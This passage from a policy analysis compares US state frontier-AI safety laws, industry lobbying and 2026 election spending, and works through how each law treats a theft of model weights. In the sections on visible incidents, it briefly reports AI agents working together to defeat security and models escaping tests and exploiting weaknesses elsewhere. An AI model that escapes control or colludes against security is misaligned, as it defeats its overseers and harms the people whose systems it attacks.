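Scott Wiener won his race in November and will enter the House in January. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Colorado voters also elected Manny Rutinel, a state legislator who had campaigned on his record of regulating AI.

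Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. It did badly in close contests. Republican Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite support from the network and a closely linked committee that reports put at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million in total.

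Both networks mostly avoided competitive general elections. The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which HR NEWS summarizes, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Primaries have fewer voters, so advertising may have more effect in them. The Intercept thought the industry also pulled back because it had realized how unpopular AI was.

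*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the results as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. An exit poll gives this some support, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their choice. But that question combined safety with complaints about data centers, which are often about electricity bills. Democrats also won almost everywhere, taking the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, so many of the same candidates would probably have won even if nobody had mentioned AI.

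The election matters for preemption mainly because it will decide who controls Congress. A Democratic majority would be less likely to pass a bill that takes power from states without strong federal rules in return, and Trahan may go ahead with her floor even without Obernolte. But President Trump could veto it, and his order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### The camps within the industry

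AI companies and their investors at first mostly opposed SB 1047 or wanted it weakened, but their positions have since diverged.

| | On SB 1047 in 2024 | In 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified approval after amendments | Endorsed SB 53, the Illinois audits and the Massachusetts evaluations; funded Public First |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and wanted federal rules | Welcomed the RAISE Act and supported the Illinois audits, but resisted the Massachusetts evaluations |
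| Google | Opposed it unless amended | Opposed the Massachusetts evaluations |
| Meta | Voiced concerns, especially about immature standards | Took no listed position on SB 53; started its own super PACs for state elections |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Helped lead the opposition | Launched Leading the Future |
| Trade groups | Asked for a veto | Sought changes to SB 53 or opposed it; called audits premature; wanted national rules |

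Anthropic's position changed the most, from wanting companies to write their own rules to wanting the government to be able to block a model's release. Both the stricter rules and the lighter laws it preferred in 2024 would bind its competitors too.

OpenAI's position has changed less than its record on individual bills suggests, because it has always preferred a single set of rules. When Congress did not provide one, OpenAI accepted state laws that matched each other, and it objected again when Massachusetts proposed something different. Brockman's donations were personal, but they supported the same preference for national rules.

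Trahan's new version removes most of the attraction of a federal law for the investors and trade groups. They were prepared to discuss audits and incident reports in return for a single national set of rules. The new version would set only minimum requirements, and companies would have to follow both those and any stricter state laws, so some of them may now prefer that Congress pass nothing.

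## The laws compared

Congress has not displaced any state frontier law, so developers' duties still depend on the state texts. The table compares the six most important texts, from SB 1047 to the recommendations California's Government Operations Agency made in November 2026. Only SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 already bind developers or will do so from January. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York replaced the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, and California's legislature has not voted on the recommendations.

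| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed (June 2025) | RAISE Act as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) | California proposals (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
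| Safety framework | Publish and follow; must amount to reasonable care | Publish and follow | Publish and follow; protections must be reasonable | Publish and follow | Publish and follow, from 2028 | Must meet state baseline standards |
| Compliance audit | Every year | None | None | None | Every year, from 2028 | Continuing, by licensed verifiers |
| Outside model evaluation | None | Optional | None | Optional | Optional | Required, from training onward |
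| Duty of care or release ban | Both | Neither | Release ban and required safeguards | Neither | Neither | Binding standards instead |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down | None | None | None | None | Developer must be able to; state can order it |
| Maximum fine (first, later) | 10%, then 30% of training compute cost, with conditions | $1 million | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million | No new amount announced |
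| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney General and emergency management agency | State regulators, relying on licensed verifiers |

Some published comparisons differ from these entries. CSIS gives the Illinois deadline for incident reports as 15 days, but the enrolled act sets it at 72 hours, as National Law Review (2026) also reports. CSIS also discusses the Illinois audit under the heading of third-party evaluations, although the audit covers only compliance.

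SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the same as in New York's June text, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. The conditions for imposing any fine would have been difficult to meet.

### A stolen model under six texts

Suppose each text in the table is fully in force, and a developer earned $600 million last year and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. The company is large enough to face the heaviest duties in every column. Someone then steals the model's weights, but nobody is hurt.

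| | Must it report the theft? | Deadline | Largest fine for not reporting | Largest first fine if poor security allowed the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $15 million, but only if the silence did harm or posed an imminent threat | $15 million |
| SB 53 | No | None | None | $1 million, if the company broke its own framework |
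| RAISE Act as passed | Yes, if the theft was demonstrable evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | $10 million | $10 million, if the company breached a safety duty |
| RAISE Act as amended | No | None | None | $1 million, if the company broke its own framework |
| SB 315 | Almost certainly not | None | None | $1 million, if the company broke its own framework |
| November 2026 proposals | Unclear | 48 hours if it counts | No new amount announced | No new amount announced |

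SB 1047 would have allowed percentage fines only for violations that caused harm or theft, or that posed an imminent threat. Failing to report a theft does not cause it, so to collect the $15 million, the Attorney General would have had to show that the failure to report was itself an imminent threat. The Attorney General might have been able to show this if the thieves were about to use the model in an attack, but not if a rival only wanted to study it. Without such a threat, the state could have asked a court only for an injunction or a declaration that the company broke the law.

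Poor security is a separate violation from failing to report. If poor security let the thief in, it caused a theft, so the fine would probably have been available even though nobody was hurt. If a court had found both violations and an imminent threat, it might have treated the failure to report as a later violation, with a maximum fine of $45 million. New York's June text had lower maximums but no such conditions, so it would have punished a failure to report more reliably.

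If a theft doesn't lead to death or injury, the company has nothing to report under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, and their respective deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours never start. Gluck's chart could give readers a different impression. It describes the two states' definitions as identical, but in one place it says the New York law has a test of "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, which was in the June version.

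Read literally, the 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers does not cover the theft of a model either, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. If someone later uses the stolen model to injure a person, the company must report it, but by then it is too late for the state to prevent the injury.

Illinois copied California's definition closely. National Law Review summarizes it as covering "certain" unauthorized access to weights, without explaining which. But an Illinois auditor who found that a company had broken a security promise would have to describe any material breach. The public might then learn of the weakness, though possibly a year or more after a theft of weights. The company could also redact details that would endanger its security.

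The November proposals would make developers report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. It is unclear whether a theft by outsiders would count as a loss of control, so the legislature should specify. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main proposals without mentioning fines. Wiblin describes a potentially heavier sanction, under which developers would have to prove that they were complying and a court could forbid further model development until they did. The invented company earns $1 million in about 15 hours, so even a short halt to development might worry it more than the current maximum fine.

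Small changes in the company's revenue or training costs would change its obligations. If it earned $400 million, the three enacted laws would not require it to follow a safety framework, and no attorney general could seek their main fines against it. SB 1047 and New York's June text would still have applied in full. If the company earned $600 million but trained the model for $90 million, those two texts would not have covered it, but it would still have the heaviest duties under the enacted laws.

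### Industry pressure

In 2025, California and New York settled on disclosure. In 2026, Illinois required audits, the Massachusetts Senate voted for model evaluations, and California's agencies recommended both. Pressure from AI companies is the most obvious explanation for the choice of disclosure in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act is one of the closest tests of that explanation.

New York's bill had the same sponsors and the same governor in June 2025 and in December. In between, technology companies lobbied Governor Hochul, the bill's release ban was removed, and its maximum fines were cut by 90%. But during those months Hochul also had the text of California's SB 53 to copy, so comparing the two versions of the bill cannot show how much of the change came from lobbying and how much from California's example.

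California's legislature could not have been copying another state's frontier law when it removed the audits from SB 53, because none existed. The Assembly committee's reference to "opposition concerns" is fairly good evidence that pressure led to the removal.

Trade groups kept up their pressure in 2026, telling Illinois legislators that audits were premature, but they lost. The largest developers had changed their position, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill. By September, developers had gone further. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in frontier development less than a week before Newsom's order, with support from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Newsom said AI chief executives were "begging for regulation".

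Legislators may find it easier to pass a rule when the companies it covers accept it. But a company may support a mild bill because it expects a harsher one. OpenAI supported the Illinois audits and then cited them as a reason for Massachusetts not to require evaluations. Its support therefore does not prove that the audits returned because of its preferences.

### Uncertain science

Newsom vetoed mandates in 2024, signed a disclosure law in 2025 and ordered a study of compulsory outside checks in 2026. These decisions provide a test of whether scientific uncertainty held him back. If it did, one would expect the science to have improved before he changed course.

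Legislators returned to mandates with stronger evidence of danger, but before they had a dependable way to measure it. The expert report by Bommasani and colleagues described growing risks in June 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The science of testing did not clearly improve, and Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing had become harder. Some draft standards now exist, and Wiblin reports that California's agency cites those of Guidelight AI Standards with approval.

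Uncertainty about AI also does not explain many of the provisions cut in 2025. A state can protect whistleblowers, or find out that a model's weights were stolen, without a mature science of AI. CSIS considers whistleblower protection effective and inexpensive, and calls its removal from the RAISE Act a missed opportunity. The shortage of auditors was a better argument against compliance audits than uncertainty about the models, and Illinois addressed that shortage by delaying the start of its audit requirement.

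The scientific explanation better accounts for why none of the three enacted laws requires outside evaluation of models. It also helps explain why legislators were reluctant to let courts decide whether a risk was unreasonable.

### The governor's bargaining power

The RAISE Act could change so much without starting again because Hochul could negotiate changes after the legislature voted. But the legislature had already removed the audits before its June vote, so those negotiations were not the reason the law lacks them.

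Governors can influence a bill without making a formal demand. Wiener accepted the cuts to SB 53 after losing an earlier bill to a veto, and he had good reason to avoid another. The public record does not show which cuts he would have accepted if assured of a signature. In Illinois, Pritzker signed the audit bill as passed, which suggests he did not object to its main terms. He too may have influenced the bill before it passed.

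A governor's power also does not determine which type of law the governor prefers. Newsom used his power against mandates in 2024 and began to push for them in 2026. CalMatters notes that many people expect him to run for president and that he promoted the November recommendations on a visit to Washington. Some observers had attributed his veto to the same ambition. Ambition could explain both decisions only if the politics of AI changed between them, which may well have happened.

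### Fear of preemption

The timing of stricter state measures mostly suggests that states did not choose disclosure to avoid federal preemption. If they had, those measures should have come when the threat was weak. CSIS notes that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still discussing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That version contained the release ban. California dropped its audits in September 2025, two months after the US Senate had rejected the moratorium. Illinois passed its audits after President Trump had ordered federal action against state laws.

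The agreement on the RAISE Act is easier to explain as an attempt to avoid a conflict with Washington, since Hochul signed the bill soon after Trump's order. But the final version included an office with rule-making power, which would be surprising if avoiding that conflict was her main concern.

The threat of federal preemption may have weakened since. Wiblin thinks preemption is almost out of the question before the new Congress meets and that weak federal rules would struggle to pass after that. He considers court challenges a bigger risk for California, particularly over free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders and the fairness of emergency shutdowns. A weaker threat of preemption might encourage California's legislators in 2027, but it cannot explain the votes in Illinois and Massachusetts months earlier.

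### Visible incidents

Audits first returned in Illinois's SB 315, which legislators passed in May 2026. Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face revealed the intrusion, so the attack did not cause their return. Legislators may have been responding to the Mythos model, which CSIS credits with raising concern in the Trump administration, but its influence on Illinois is a guess. The Massachusetts Senate voted in the same month as the disclosures about the attack, so it is unclear from the dates whether the attack influenced that vote.

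California makes the connection explicit. The recitals of the state's September order refer to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and to agents working together to defeat companies' security. When the governor released the recommendations in November, he cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

The recommendations also match what happened, which is a more specific link than a general increase in public concern. Wider incident reporting would cover events like the Hugging Face attack, and tested shutdown plans would address agents that keep running after an escape.

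Some of the ideas predated the incidents, however. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended outside evaluation in 2025, SB 813 was already before the legislature, and Anthropic had called for binding regulation in June 2026. The attack probably made existing proposals more urgent and easier to defend, and it exposed a fault in SB 53's reporting rule that legislators could otherwise have ignored.

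### What six texts cannot establish

The five explanations could combine in 32 ways even if each were simply present or absent, and there are only six texts to compare. A factor that seems decisive in one state may have mattered only because another was also present. For example, new evidence of danger might have helped persuade companies to accept audits and also persuaded legislators directly.

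Similarities among the laws may reflect a small group of people learning from one another, as well as states reaching the same conclusion separately. New York and Illinois copied California, and many of the same companies lobbied on each bill. CSIS points out that some experts worked on several sets of rules. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code of practice, while Rishi Bommasani helped write both California's expert report and the EU code.

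Comparing Newsom's decisions over time removes differences between governors, but AI models, companies' positions and his own career all changed between 2024 and 2026. The cases are also mostly bills that passed or came close to passing, so they cannot show how often opposition keeps a legislator from introducing a bill.

The comparison cannot show which law would make people safer. SB 1047 never took effect, and the Illinois audits have not begun. Catastrophes are rare, so several years without one under any of these laws would be weak evidence that the law worked.

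### Colorado and Virginia

Laws on AI used in decisions about people provide a rough check on the pattern. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in matters such as hiring, housing and lending. Governor Polis signed it despite reservations. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a weaker law based on notices.

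Virginia's legislature passed a bill with a similar duty of care in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would discourage investment and burden smaller companies, and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination.

So far, these cases resemble SB 1047. Businesses opposed a duty of care, a governor had doubts about it, and the state ended up with a lighter law or none. Scientific uncertainty is a less convincing explanation here. Discrimination is hard to measure, but investigators can examine thousands of real hiring or lending decisions, and no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes.

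Colorado then loosened its law, replacing the duty of care with notices, in the same month that Illinois legislators voted to require audits of frontier developers. One likely reason for the difference is that Colorado's original act affected more companies. It covered ordinary employers, lenders and landlords that used AI, while the Illinois audit requirement applies only to the largest frontier developers. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act, so federal pressure probably mattered more there than for the frontier laws.

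Virginia has since taken a different route by enacting a system for independent verification organizations, as Connecticut did, according to CSIS. California's recommendations leave out discrimination, but their coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms, CalMatters reports. The licensing rules might carry over, but the expertise would do so less easily, since a specialist in biological weapons may know little about hiring.

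### How analysts read the comparison

Analysts disagree mainly about whether disclosure is enough for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, recommends starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to report stolen model weights or undergo compliance audits, which can follow a company's framework as it changes.

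CSIS analyzed the bills up to June 2026 and saw them converging on narrow disclosure rules. It suggested that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", as other states moved quickly toward its less controversial text. The wording of the New York and Illinois laws supports this. CSIS also thought Michigan's stricter bill might become lighter and that the kill switch had lost support. But within six months, Massachusetts senators had added audits and evaluations to a bill that CSIS counted among the lightest, and California's agency had revived the kill switch.

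CSIS considered the common rules insufficient. It cited a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for managing risk. It also expected the case for a legal duty to withhold dangerous models to grow stronger, and gave the example of Mythos, which Anthropic chose not to release widely, though another company might have. CSIS wrote that no authority could have compelled that choice, but it also reported that two months later the federal government used export controls to restrict access to the model.

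CSIS is more cautious about regulating auditors because it fears that legal duties and penalties could drive away independent researchers and leave too few evaluators. The Illinois act sets no penalty for a careless auditor, so this concern applies more to the licenses that California's agency wants. Wiblin also thinks there are too few evaluators, but he supports the licenses and wants more people and money in the field.

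Wiblin disagrees with AEI most sharply about timing. He thinks AI could begin to do essentially all the work of developing its successors as early as summer 2027, and he wants California to have the power to limit this before then. *Trust but Verify* takes a more gradual approach, using SB 53 to gather evidence for later rules. California may not have time to collect much of that evidence if Wiblin's forecast is right. But if the state acts early and he is wrong, it could commit itself to standards and tests that a few more years of reports and audits would have shown to be poor.
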